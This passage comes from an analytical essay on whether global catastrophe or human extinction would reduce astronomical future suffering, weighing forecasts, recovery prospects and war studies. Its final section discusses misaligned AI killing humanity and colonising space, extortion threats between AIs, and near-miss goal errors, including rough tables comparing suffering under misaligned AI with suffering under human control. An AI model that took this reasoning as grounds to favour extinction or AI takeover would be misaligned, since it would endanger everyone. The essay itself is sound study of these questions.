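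The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. Dividing each estimate for extinction by the matching one for catastrophe gives a rough value for *e*. The last column of the table shows how much the survivors' risk of a long, miserable future could rise, in relative terms, before the catastrophe raised the overall risk.

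| Estimate | Global catastrophe | Extinction | Rough value of *e* | Limit on the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey, nuclear wars | 10% | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| 2008 survey, all wars | 30% | 4% | 13% | 15% |
| 2022 superforecasters, all causes | 9% | 1% | 11% | 12% |
| 2022 experts, all causes | 20% | 6% | 30% | 43% |

On all of these estimates, humanity would probably survive a global catastrophe. The experts' higher value for *e* has limited relevance to climate change or war, because the tournament's totals also include AI, the risk on which experts and superforecasters disagreed most. Their forecasts were closest on nuclear war. The median estimates of the chance that nuclear war would cause extinction by 2100 were 0.55 per cent among experts in the field and 0.074 per cent among superforecasters, both lower than the 1 per cent in 2008. Ord had guessed 0.1 per cent for the following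 century, although his figure also covered outcomes in which people survive but humanity permanently loses its potential.

Some newer work measures the danger differently. In 2024, RAND researchers assessed six kinds of threat for the US government and found that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably keep increasing for the next decade. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a Lancet Commission of 37 experts compared 17 threats to health up to 2100 and put nuclear war near the top. The commission counted disability-adjusted life years, which are years of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. This is a sensible way to compare a war with tobacco or obesity, but we can't learn much about extinction from it. If the count stops in 2100, a disaster that kills almost everyone scores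 nearly as high as one that kills everyone, even though the survivors could have descendants for the next billion years.

### Why these estimates are weak

Humans have never gone extinct, so forecasters can't check their methods against past cases. ÓhÉigeartaigh says researchers have to "fumble in the dark with what we have". Some of the threats are extremely rare, some are new, and others depend on several disasters interacting. A 2015 review gave probabilities from 0.00003 to 5 per cent for different scenarios that could end in irreversible collapse. Ord estimates a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe this century, but says such figures are meant to show only the right order of magnitude.

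About half the experts in the tournament dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, and many people in that movement worry about extinction. The superforecasters had shown their skill on questions that were resolved within about two years, which may be weak evidence that they can forecast as far ahead as 2100. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk, but this doesn't prove that the lower estimates were right.

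Estimates can also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of a percentage, equivalent to the difference between one in 20 million and 5 per cent. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that experts and superforecasters may be less susceptible, but they answered in only one format, so nobody knows how much less.

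These weaknesses don't help the case for hastening extinction. If forecasters have overestimated *e*, nearly every global catastrophe would leave survivors, and almost any increase in the survivors' risk of misery would raise the overall risk. If forecasters have greatly underestimated *e*, a catastrophe could lower the overall risk of misery even though survivors faced a worse future. But there is no good evidence that forecasters have made this mistake, and anyone relying on that possibility would need some.

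### Could survivors rebuild industry?

The survivors of a global catastrophe might never regain modern technology. They could then live as farmers or foragers for thousands of years until something else killed them. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argues in *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, a 2015 GiveWell post, that recovery is much more likely than not but that nobody should be confident of it.

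There is almost no precedent to learn from. The Black Death is thought to have killed between 17 and 45 per cent of the world's population, and civilisation recovered. But it came before the rapid scientific progress of the last few centuries, so it can't show whether such progress would resume after a catastrophe. The First World War, the 1918 influenza pandemic and the Second World War each killed around 5 per cent of the world's people or fewer. By one estimate, epidemics killed 90 per cent of the Indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. That loss was on the relevant scale, but Europeans brought their own technology and took over the land, so it doesn't show what the survivors could have achieved alone.

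Farming societies and cities look easier to recover than industry. Civilisations arose independently in several parts of the world, including China and the Americas, and many rose again after collapsing. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that no industrial revolution has been completely independent of others, because regions were already trading by then. Historians Beckstead consulted disagreed about how much this matters. David Christian thought that a species that can pass on large amounts of knowledge would almost inevitably learn to use fossil fuels. Joel Mokyr thought that advanced technology required an unusual scientific culture that developed in Europe, and that without it nobody would have invented computers or antibiotics.

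Survivors would have a great advantage over the first people to industrialise because they would know it could be done. They would also have books, machines to take apart and probably some engineers. Carl Shulman, a researcher cited by the Center on Long-Term Risk, guessed that the risk of never recovering would be fairly low even after a nuclear war that killed the overwhelming majority of people. But books would be less useful without the research skills that scientists learn from each other and never write down. Beckstead worries that a catastrophe could stop scientists from passing on this knowledge, especially if it struck the relatively few places where most new science is done.

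Fuel could be another obstacle, since people have already taken much of the coal, oil and metal that was easiest to reach. Robin Hanson thinks this would probably matter little, because growth rates don't seem to have depended much on natural resources. The Center on Long-Term Risk objects that growth may still require some minimum amount of them. A war could leave most of the remaining fuel in the ground, but anyone trying to cause extinction by burning fossil fuels would use up what the survivors might need.

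Hanson estimates that humanity would return to its present population and productivity within twenty thousand years, once survivors could share innovations and grow at the rate of early farming societies. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people would be enough to revive the species eventually. A population has to double 23 times to grow from 1,000 people to 8.2 billion, so Hanson's estimate allows about 870 years per doubling. The table applies that rate to larger groups of survivors and compares it with growth at three children per woman, as in Tomasik's example, assuming modern death rates and generations of 30 years.

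| Survivors | Doublings needed | Years at 870 per doubling | Years at three children per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 million (1%) | 6.6 | 5,800 | 390 |
| 820,000 (0.01%) | 13.3 | 11,600 | 780 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 20,000 | 1,340 |

The true figure could fall well outside this range. Survivors without modern medicine would lose many more children, so three births per woman might not be enough for the population to grow. If survivors kept even basic medicine and good seeds, their population could grow much faster than that of early farmers. The table covers only population, and a world with eight billion people might still lack advanced technology.

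How people organise themselves may affect how quickly they recover. Jehn and colleagues discuss research on the cold decades after 536 CE, which some scholars treat as a partial analogue of nuclear winter. Societies with broad political participation and decentralised decision-making generally fared better. This is encouraging, but those societies still had neighbours and were not trying to rebuild an industrial economy.

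A long delay in recovering would expose survivors to further disasters. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated in 2019, from how long our genus has survived, that the probability of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 per year. At that upper limit, the risk would be about 2.3 per cent over twenty thousand years and about two in three over a million years without recovery. The risk would be higher for a few thousand people living close together, because a local disaster could kill them all. People who never recovered would therefore probably die out eventually, but most likely not for a very long time.

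Even if recovery took the full twenty thousand years, it would use up only one fifty-thousandth of the billion years in Pettigrew's long futures. So a war that killed all but a thousand people could still leave almost all of a long future possible, whether happy or miserable.

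## Would a civilisation rebuilt after a catastrophe be worse than ours?

If survivors of a global catastrophe could eventually rebuild, the argument about misery depends on what they would build. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh say little about this, except that wars reduce the scope for international cooperation. Brian Tomasik discussed it much more fully in a 2013 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He set extinction aside and asked how a catastrophe would change the societies that survived it.

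### From catastrophe to careless technology

Tomasik judges a possible future largely by how well people with different values cooperate. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) explains why, using the example of two groups that both hope to control the future. One wants to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and the other wants to end the suffering of wild animals. If they fight, each has an even chance of getting everything it wants (worth 100) or nothing, so fighting is worth 50 to each. If they instead agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the first group cares about least, each might value the deal at about 60, so both would do better than by fighting.

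People who care mainly about suffering have a strong interest in such deals, because they are few and would probably lose an all-out contest. Tomasik thinks a deal would be easiest to reach before the first spacecraft leave to settle other star systems. Once settlers have spread across our supercluster of galaxies, one round of talks would take about 110 million years.

A catastrophe could prevent a deal by ruining economies and displacing people, which would make war more likely. War makes it harder for governments to cooperate with rivals. It also speeds up the development of dangerous technology, because governments invest heavily in it and take more risks to get it first. Tomasik's main example is the atomic bomb. During the Second World War, the United States employed more than 130,000 people to build it and spent about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. International conflict also led India,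 Pakistan and Israel to start their own programmes.

Tomasik worries most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people at most mental tasks and might let its builder take over the world. Countries that cooperated could build it slowly and include safeguards against suffering, while countries in a race would use whatever design worked first, even if it created huge numbers of suffering digital minds. Tomasik guesses that the future could be 10, 50, 100 or even 1,000 per cent worse in expectation if countries raced to build AGI than if they developed it cautiously.

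A catastrophe could make a rebuilt civilisation worse in two other ways, even without a war. First, desperate or frightened people have less energy to spare for the suffering of others, especially beings as unfamiliar as digital minds. Second, if the catastrophe destroyed today's institutions, survivors would have to start again. Tomasik thinks modern society is remarkably humane by historical standards, so he sees starting again as a gamble that could easily turn out worse. One possible result is a technologically advanced dictatorship.

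This last argument depends on the claim that our own society is unusually good. Lukas Gloor gives some reasons to doubt that claim in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, last updated in 2021. Despite a general trend towards kindness, the number of animals that the food industry harms has not fallen. If a few enormous disasters account for most violent deaths, several decades without a world war are also weak evidence that the danger has passed.

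### Reasons to expect something no worse

Tomasik also considers how a catastrophe might improve the future. A shared danger can bring enemies together. In the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, two hostile groups at a summer camp began to cooperate when they had to solve a problem they shared. Countries founded the United Nations after the Second World War for a similar reason. But Tomasik thinks wars usually cause more wars, as the First World War led to the Second.

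A poorer world might also develop technology more slowly, giving people more time to consider its risks. But prosperity also gives people time to think and makes them less hostile to each other, so Tomasik can't tell which effect would be larger. He is also unsure how hardship affects compassion. Many of the people he knows who care most about suffering have been through severe trauma or depression. This evidence is only anecdotal, but it conflicts with his claim that desperate people care less about others.

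Simon Knutsson objects that survivors' descendants could not colonise space if they were always fighting each other. Only the more cooperative civilisations would get that far, so those that did might be more peaceful than ours. Tomasik replies that authoritarian rule or fierce loyalty to one's own group could also keep the peace. An empire could maintain order among its citizens for thousands of years and still be indifferent to animals or digital minds.

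The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that societies where a small group exploits everyone else can grow by copying technology but struggle to invent it. If that is right, societies that share power more widely should tend to dominate in the long run, which is another reason for hope. Tomasik grants the point but thinks technology is more inevitable than democracy, because military competition forces societies to develop new technology. He cites China as a country that is technologically advanced but not democratic.

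These arguments would matter even if most societies after a catastrophe were terrible, because suffering on an astronomical scale depends mainly on the few societies that eventually reach space.

### What war does to the people who live through it

Researchers can't observe a rebuilt civilisation, but they have often surveyed people after wars. Bauer et al. (2016) reached a fairly hopeful conclusion in *Can War Foster Cooperation?* after reanalysing data from 16 studies that compared people who had suffered more violence with people who had suffered less in the same war. Those who had suffered more scored 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations higher on an index of cooperation, which covered behaviour such as joining local groups, voting and being generous in experimental games. This is a small effect, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

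The extra generosity went mainly to people on the victims' own side. In the games, exposure to violence raised cooperation with members of the same group by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person to the 60th percentile. The increase towards outsiders was only 0.04 standard deviations and not statistically significant. In one study from Sierra Leone, people who had experienced violence were less selfish by 23 percentage points when sharing money with someone from their own village, but no more generous than others to someone from a distant village. In Tajikistan, where the civil war had often set neighbours against each other, victims trusted their fellow villagers less.

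*Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence* (Barceló, 2025) uses much more evidence, from 172 studies in more than 50 countries. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations. Its last column covers only experiments and quasi-experiments, which are better at separating cause from coincidence.

| Outcome | All studies | Stronger designs |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility to former enemies | 0.07 | 0.07 |
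| Feeling threatened by them | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Identifying with one's own group | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Voting for one's own group | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Joining social groups | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Trust in people generally | About 0 | About 0 |
| Altruism | 0.05, not significant | Below 0, not significant |

The increase in joining groups may not be real, since it was no longer statistically significant once Barceló corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The increase in hostility to former enemies remained after the same correction, and did not fade noticeably with time. Terrorism seems to have similar effects, and estimates of the rise in hostility to outsiders range from 0.09 to 0.13.

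Barceló found no systematic increase in authoritarian attitudes, extreme politics or intolerance of groups that had played no part in the war. People who learn to hate one enemy do not generally seem to become harsher towards everyone. This is mildly encouraging for animals and digital minds, which would not be anyone's former enemies. But Tomasik's argument depends most on deals between rival powers, which hostility between former enemies would prevent.

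*Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?*, a natural experiment among Turkish conscripts, found that exposure to armed conflict made them more opposed to peaceful ways of settling disputes, more hostile to minorities and more likely to support right-wing parties. There was little sign that it made them more cooperative. The design deliberately excludes practical reasons people in a devastated village might have to help each other, such as the need for protection. Survivors of a global catastrophe would have those reasons, so they might cooperate more than the conscripts did, at least with people nearby.

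Results can also depend on how researchers measure exposure to war. *Conflict and social capital* links recorded acts of war in Ukraine to less helpful behaviour, but finds that people who report more experience of the war behave more helpfully. Barceló, too, found larger benefits when studies relied on people's own reports, perhaps because people who are active in their communities remember or report more violence.

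A deeper problem is that nearly everyone in these studies has lived through a war. FREE Policy Briefs (2025) reports that most studies find lower trust among direct victims, but even the comparison groups were affected to some degree. If a war made a whole country more suspicious, comparing its citizens with each other would miss most of the change. Bauer et al. likewise warn that their data can't show what war does to society as a whole.

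### Storms, democracy and the Black Death

Studies of natural disasters come closer to measuring effects on whole countries. In *Storm Autocracies*, Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu (2022) used the timing and strength of storms that hit island countries between 1950 and 2020 to estimate how storms affect politics. Since governments don't control the weather, a political change that regularly follows storms is probably a result of them. On average, a country's score on a standard scale from autocracy to democracy fell by about 4 per cent in the year after a storm. According to Deakin University's *Disaster aid helps fund rise of 'storm autocrats' in island nations*, the score continued to fall for another six or seven years.

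The researchers did not find the same effect in landlocked or coastal countries, so it may depend on conditions specific to islands. The university's headline also suggests that foreign aid helps these governments tighten their control, but after a global catastrophe there might be nobody left to send it.

*Climate Change, Political Conflict, and Democratic Resilience* (Beacham, Hafner-Burton and Schneider, 2024) finds that the combined effects of climate change significantly reduce the quality of democracy, because disasters lead to unrest and governments respond with repression. This supports the worry that a hotter world would be less free as well as poorer. But a future with less democracy is still very far from one that is worse than extinction.

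The evidence from the largest disaster, the Black Death, points the other way. It killed between 30 and 60 per cent of Europe's population, according to *How the Black Death Changed European History*. Workers became scarce compared with land, so survivors could bargain for better terms or move elsewhere, and serfdom eventually collapsed. *Pandemics and Political Development* (Gingerich and Vogler, 2021) found that the areas of German-speaking central Europe that the plague hit hardest were more likely to develop inclusive political institutions and a fairer distribution of land. Nearly six centuries later, these areas also gave significantly fewer votes to the Nazis in the elections of 1930 and July 1932.

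A terrible disaster can leave politics better for a very long time, but it doesn't always. *Political Competition and Economic Divergence* reports that local self-government advanced in western Germany after the plague but not in the east, even among otherwise similar cities on either side of historic borders. Construction and manufacturing in the east also fell by a third compared with the west. Scarce labour can help workers demand freedom, but it also gives landowners a reason to keep them by force.

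Nobody has data on a disaster that kills 99 per cent of people everywhere. Even the Black Death left at least 40 per cent of Europeans alive, with their farms, churches and laws still in place. A civilisation might also need thousands of years to recover, whereas half of the studies in Barceló's review measured attitudes within 11 years of the violence, and only about a quarter did so after more than 20 years.

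The evidence about war is therefore most useful for judging a catastrophe that leaves much of industry intact. Survivors could then rebuild their armies and develop AGI while they still hated each other. After a much deeper collapse, those hatreds would probably fade long before anyone could build advanced machines. To judge that case, we would need to know whether our society is kinder than a typical one with the same technology, and we can't learn that from surveys of survivors.

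### Gloor's two questions

Gloor writes for people whose main practical concern is preventing very bad outcomes, above all suffering on an astronomical scale. This would almost certainly require space colonisation, the spread of humans, their descendants or their machines beyond Earth. Gloor therefore asks whether a given catastrophe would prevent space colonisation or only delay it, and whether a second civilisation, if it eventually reached space, would cause more suffering than ours.

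A delay of thousands of years makes little difference by itself, because galaxies last for billions. Gloor estimates that a large catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, would have an 80 to 93 per cent chance of merely delaying colonisation. He had not studied the matter in detail, and relied partly on conversations with people who had. He is mainly unsure whether some unusual catastrophe might kill everyone directly, and is more confident that survivors would recover.

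He thinks a second civilisation would more likely than not be worse, but has little confidence in this. If fossil fuels had run out, technology would develop more slowly, which might spread power more evenly between countries. Nobody knows whether that would encourage arms races or prevent them. People might also be poorer than we were at the same level of technology, but have lived in settled societies for longer, which could make them wiser or more conformist.

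The earlier calculation about survivors can combine these two answers. Let *d* be the chance that a catastrophe only delays colonisation, and let *m* and *m′* now be the chances that our present civilisation and a rebuilt one lead to astronomical misery. If nothing replaces humans after extinction, the catastrophe raises the overall chance of misery only if

*m′* / *m* > 1 / *d*.

The rebuilt civilisation has to be about 8 per cent more likely than ours to end in misery if *d* is 93 per cent, and 25 per cent more likely if *d* is 80 per cent. If our own chance is one in ten, the threshold is between about 10.8 and 12.5 per cent. The evidence on survivors is too weak to show that a rebuilt civilisation would exceed this threshold, even though it seems low.

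For extreme pessimists, the threshold might be impossible to meet. Suppose someone thinks our present course has an 85 per cent chance of ending in astronomical misery, and that *d* is 80 per cent. Even if every rebuilt civilisation ended in misery, the overall chance would fall to 80 per cent. The higher we think our own chance of misery is, the less a rebuilt civilisation's chance can exceed it.

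But a rebuilt civilisation could also cause worse misery, without being any likelier to cause it. To allow for this, we can compare the expected amount of suffering instead of the chance of it, and the same threshold of 8 to 25 per cent applies. Tomasik's guesses about technology races then give some idea of what it would take. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a catastrophe raises the chance of a careless race from 50 to 70 per cent:

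| How much worse a race makes the future | Rise in expected suffering if civilisation recovers | Above 8%? | Above 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | No | No |
| 50% | 8% | Barely | No |
| 100% | 13% | Yes | No |
| 1,000% | 33% | Yes | Yes |

Whether catastrophes increase expected suffering depends on which values within the range of Tomasik's guesses are used, so his argument can't settle the question. It shows only that catastrophes could increase expected suffering through this one mechanism, if a race would be bad enough.

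The calculation also gives no weight to the billions of people who might die in the catastrophe, the generations who would live among the ruins, or the happiness that the catastrophe would prevent. A war that killed half of humanity would count as an improvement if it made astronomical misery even slightly less likely. Gloor points out that anyone who thinks it very important to avoid the involuntary deaths of people now alive will favour our present course, whatever the answers to his two questions. If another species could take our place after extinction, the threshold would be lower, because extinction would no longer guarantee an end to the risk.

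### Doubts about preventing catastrophes

In 2013, Tomasik thought that even a pure negative utilitarian might want to prevent catastrophes, though he called the question quite unsettled. In July 2015 he added that he had become less hopeful. He now thought some catastrophes had a real chance of causing complete extinction, compared with their chance of merely causing chaos and conflict. In the calculation, this means a lower estimate of *d*. He no longer supported efforts to reduce the risk of extinction, except from AI, which he treats very differently because machines could spread suffering through space after humans were gone.

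Gloor tentatively agrees. He estimates that preventing every catastrophe of this kind would make space colonisation 10 to 20 per cent more likely. Prevention would also make the world more stable and probably keep its values more humane, but he doubts these benefits would make up for this. If he and Tomasik are right, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's claim could be wrong for some catastrophes, at least for someone who cares only about the total amount of suffering. Gloor admits that this is counterintuitive and that new insights could change his mind.

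Both are even more wary of measures that would only help civilisation recover after a collapse. Disaster shelters, for example, would not prevent the chaos that worries Tomasik, but would make it more likely that someone survived to colonise space. But Gloor adds that new ways of producing food after a collapse might let survivors rebuild from a less desperate starting point, which could make the second civilisation safer.

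Tomasik and Gloor both oppose causing or supporting a catastrophe. Tomasik says people should never support one, even if it would improve the far future, because so many others care deeply about preventing catastrophes. Gloor says people who share his priorities should not increase the risk of extinction and should look for more cooperative ways to reduce suffering. They doubt only that preventing these disasters is a good use of effort for someone whose sole aim is to reduce suffering.

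Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who takes suffering-focused views seriously, reaches a more mixed conclusion. He thinks a catastrophe could make astronomical suffering more likely if it damaged international cooperation without slowing technology much, or if it left survivors with less humane values. He also thinks it would reduce the chance that anyone ever had the technology to cause suffering on that scale, but only slightly, because civilisation would probably recover. On balance, he sees some promise in preventing the catastrophes that would most damage global cooperation. He doubts that preventing extinction is clearly good, but warns that deliberate attempts to cause it could raise the risk of a catastrophe that leaves survivors.

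## Would misaligned AI end suffering or spread it?

A nuclear war would destroy much of the technology that survivors would need to rebuild. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could kill everyone and keep its technology intact. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object to hastening extinction this way because AI might disempower humanity without killing it. But even an AI that did kill everyone would still exist afterwards, and it might create new suffering.

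### Extinction without an empty future

Lukas Gloor argues in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* that nuclear and biological disasters set technology back, perhaps permanently, whereas superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would push technology to its limits. An AI with almost any long-term goal could use more energy, materials and computing power, and nearly all of these lie beyond Earth. It would therefore have a reason to colonise space even if its goal had nothing to do with space. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible.

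Brian Tomasik considers some exceptions in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*. An AI that cared only about its own reward signal might stay on Earth, though a sophisticated one might still want to expand into space to guard against alien attack. An AI might also kill everyone and never leave Earth if it stopped searching once it found a good enough plan, or if its makers had built it to stay here and that restriction survived every later change to its design. Tomasik doubts that machines too simple to colonise space could cause extinction, because people could fight back or wait somewhere safe until the machines stopped working.

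If he is right, most AIs that could kill everyone could also spread through space. The anonymous *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* also treats it as unlikely that an AI would end human history and then stop.

For someone who cares about suffering in any mind, the table of four futures therefore needs two cells for extinction instead of one. One would cover an empty future, and the other a civilisation of machines that could last as long as any human one.

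### Workers, experiments and threats

Hardly anyone expects a misaligned AI to cause suffering for its own sake. In a 2017 talk, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk as *S-risks*, Max Daniel compares the danger to factory farming, where suffering on a huge scale is a by-product of producing food.

A superintelligent AI would probably need robots, virtual scientists and smaller programs to manage parts of its work. If these learned through something like pain, as people learn not to touch a hot plate, the AI might create vast numbers of suffering minds as a by-product. Gloor thinks an AI indifferent to suffering would do this for even the slightest benefit.

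Such minds may not be necessary, though. Tomasik quotes Schneider's argument that a superintelligence might do better without consciousness. In people, consciousness goes with unfamiliar tasks that need attention, while an experienced driver can follow a familiar road with very little conscious attention. Tomasik is sympathetic to this argument. Once an AI's factories were running, a few intelligent supervisors might be enough, and the rest of the machinery could follow fixed routines without hunger, fear or conflict. The case for flexible minds is stronger if several powerful AIs share the future, because each would have to keep predicting the others and reacting quickly. Gloor therefore suspects that such a future would contain more sentient programs than one under a single AI.

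Simulations are another possible source of suffering. An AI might simulate evolution to learn how intelligence arises, or simulate other planets to estimate how likely it is to meet aliens. If the simulated animals were detailed enough to be sentient, the AI would recreate the suffering of nature many times over. The scientist Stephen Wolfram has argued that the only way to find out what some complex systems do is to run them step by step. If so, an AI trying to understand brains or ecosystems might need many detailed simulations.

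Physics limits how detailed the simulations could be. Tomasik doubts that a computer smaller than a planet could simulate that planet exactly, so an AI with billions of planets could run at most billions of exact copies. To run more, it would have to simplify. It might model the rocks and weather roughly and save the detail for the animals, or it might use coarse models like those ecologists already have, which presumably contain nothing that can suffer. Nobody knows how much detail a useful simulation would need, or how much detail a simulated animal would need in order to feel anything.

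Conflict could cause suffering more deliberately. Daniel illustrates this with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a man called Matt wants a digital copy of a woman, Greta, to run her owner's home. When she refuses, he speeds up her experience so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. He makes her suffer only to get her to obey. Powerful AIs competing for resources might make similar threats against enormous numbers of minds, either during a struggle for control of Earth or much later, if one of them met another civilisation.

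A threat like this works only against an agent that cares about the victims. Gloor points out that an AI with human values could therefore attract threats that a paperclip maximiser would not. This is one way partial success at alignment could make the future worse.

### Almost the right goals

Tomasik uses the term "near miss" on his website, Reducing Suffering, for an AI whose goals are close to human values but slightly wrong. Such an AI might fill the universe with minds like ours, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have little reason to create them except for research.

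In one of his examples, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible. But the AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of creatures with severe mental illness. In a more extreme example, the AI has a perfect description of human values, but an error reverses the sign, so it tries to bring about whatever people most want to avoid.

Tomasik calls the reversed sign a toy example, since programmers could use error-correcting memory and have separate teams check the goal. But people do make mistakes of this kind. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked its IT staff about a suspicious email. A reply of gibberish would have done no harm, but the staff member who answered typed "legitimate" instead of the intended "illegitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account.

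A crude calculation shows why someone who wants to prevent suffering might worry about even a tiny chance of such an error. Suppose an ordinary future would contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that cared about suffering could remove at most that millionth, while one with the sign reversed would add nearly all the rest. If the chance of a reversal were above about one in a million, trying to give the AI this concern would do more harm than good. Someone who wanted to create happiness would have much less to fear, because the universe now contains very little happiness to lose. Tomasik is undecided about whether the argument succeeds.

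He also suggests how near-miss risk might change with more alignment research, which tries to give AI the goals its makers intend. The risk would be close to zero with no such research, because the AI's goals would be nowhere near human ones, and zero with perfect research. It must peak somewhere in between, so more research could raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of the peak we are on.

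Whether near misses would be worse on the whole than AIs with unrelated goals is less clear. An AI that misunderstood happiness might still refuse to torture anyone, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate suffering whenever doing so helped it make paperclips. Some near misses might misunderstand sentience so badly that they created very little of it. Gloor thinks most failed attempts at alignment would produce about as much suffering as an AI with random goals. On both views, the danger comes from a few exceptionally bad cases.

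An AI could also do what its makers wanted and cause immense suffering because their values were poor. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) argues that people working on AI governance have neglected this possibility. An AI that shared the values of present-day societies might expand factory farming, for example, or make existing attitudes to animals permanent. Gloor worries that people might fix a definition of suffering too early and leave out digital minds as simple as insects.

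### Can machines suffer?

These dangers depend on different assumptions about which minds can suffer:

| Source of suffering | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The AI's workers and subprocesses | Robots or programs that do ordinary work can suffer, even if nobody modelled them on animals |
| Simulations | A simulated brain can suffer, and the AI simulates brains in enough detail |
| Conflict and extortion | The victims can suffer, but they could be living people or animals |
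| Near misses | The minds that the AI creates on purpose can suffer, but they could be biological |

Conflict and near misses could therefore cause suffering even if machines felt nothing. But digital minds would probably take far fewer resources to create than biological ones, so a future without sentient machines would contain many fewer victims.

Daniel said in 2017 that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow for artificial sentience in principle. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges in its guide to s-risks that the idea remains controversial, but more people now take it seriously. In 2022, Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had publicly claimed that the company's chatbot was sentient. Less than four years later, the Center for Reducing Suffering's *The AI Welfare Question* reported that AI welfare was no longer a fringe concern in the field. It summarises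 a 2024 paper by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and others, who argue that researchers and governments should prepare now because some AI systems might come to deserve moral consideration. Their argument doesn't depend on showing that any machine can suffer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, likewise says that digital suffering could happen if the minds in question are sentient.

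Some philosophers think a being might have moral standing even if it can't suffer. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that autonomy could give a being moral standing even if nothing could be good or bad for it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, also allow that digital minds might have some basis for moral status other than sentience. If Mogensen is right, people could wrong a machine that can't suffer. But a universe full of such machines would contain no suffering, so this part of the debate matters more for how people should treat AI than for s-risks.

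Gloor thinks that even a 5 per cent chance of machine sentience would matter a great deal, because there could be so many machines. Suppose that, if machines can suffer, a future would contain a thousand times as much digital suffering as biological suffering. With a 5 per cent chance that they can, the expected digital suffering would still be 50 times the biological amount.

Someone who was sure that machines could never suffer would instead conclude that an AI that killed everyone would end human suffering without adding new suffering, unless it created new biological minds. For that person, the strongest objections would be the deaths of billions of people and the chance that the AI would leave some people alive in terrible conditions.

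Belief in machine sentience can also make human extinction look more attractive. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, warns that some utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful machines and might risk human extinction to create it. Like people who fear digital suffering, they would be assuming that machines can be sentient, which is uncertain, but they are much more hopeful about what the machines would feel.

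### Would people do any better?

Even if a misaligned AI would create suffering, people with the same technology might create more. The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* is more hopeful, arguing that an AI under human control would very likely have at least some humane values and a strong concern for unnecessary suffering, which would make the worst outcomes much less likely. It adds that if there was suffering elsewhere in the universe, such an AI would also be more likely to do something about it.

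Gloor reasons similarly. A compassionate superintelligence might still run simulations and use sentient programs, but it would accept some inefficiency to reduce suffering. It could run fewer simulations, make them less detailed, and design robots that were happy most of the time. He is more cautious about alignment research, because of near misses. He expects it to be roughly neutral or slightly good for reducing suffering if researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and strongly good if they take care to avoid those failures.

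Tomasik tried to make the comparison explicit by inventing some numbers. The units are arbitrary, and a larger figure means more suffering:

| Source of suffering | Misaligned AI | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and subprocesses | 20 | 30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | 80 | 60 |
| Extreme projects that people would think crazy | 10 | – |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | 100 |
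| Wild nature in space, real or simulated | – | 3 |
| Sadists with powerful computers | – | 15 |
| Ways to make the universe larger or longer-lasting | 100 | 70 |
| Ways to reduce suffering that nobody has thought of yet | – | −50 |
| Total | 210 | 228 |

On these figures, misaligned AI causes about 8 per cent less suffering than human control. Anthony DiGiovanni cites Tomasik's essay when he says, very tentatively, that misaligned AI might cause slightly less suffering than humans would. His conclusion is therefore not independent support for Tomasik's. Tomasik himself says that the analysis has "huge error bars", and small changes to his figures can reverse the result:

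| Change to the estimates | Misaligned AI | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 228 |
| The simulations that people value cause a fifth less suffering | 210 | 208 |
| New ways to reduce suffering turn out twice as useful | 210 | 178 |
| Nobody can make the universe larger or longer-lasting | 110 | 158 |
| The AI's goal is to minimise something, such as cancer | 60 | 228 |

The last row is based on Tomasik's suggestion that an AI with a minimising goal would try to make the universe smaller, which would prevent suffering. He guesses that such AIs would be less common than those that try to maximise something.

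The largest difference between the two columns comes from the simulations that people would value for their own sake. Paperclips are inert, but people value experiences, and experiences need minds. Most of the simulated lives might be good, but some could contain horrors that nobody intended or cared about, such as the suffering of conscious victims in a violent video game or of insects on the ceiling at a simulated party. Gloor accepts this part of the argument. He thinks an AI with human values would be more likely than one with random goals to create sources of suffering that people overlooked, such as animals in a nature simulation run for its beauty.

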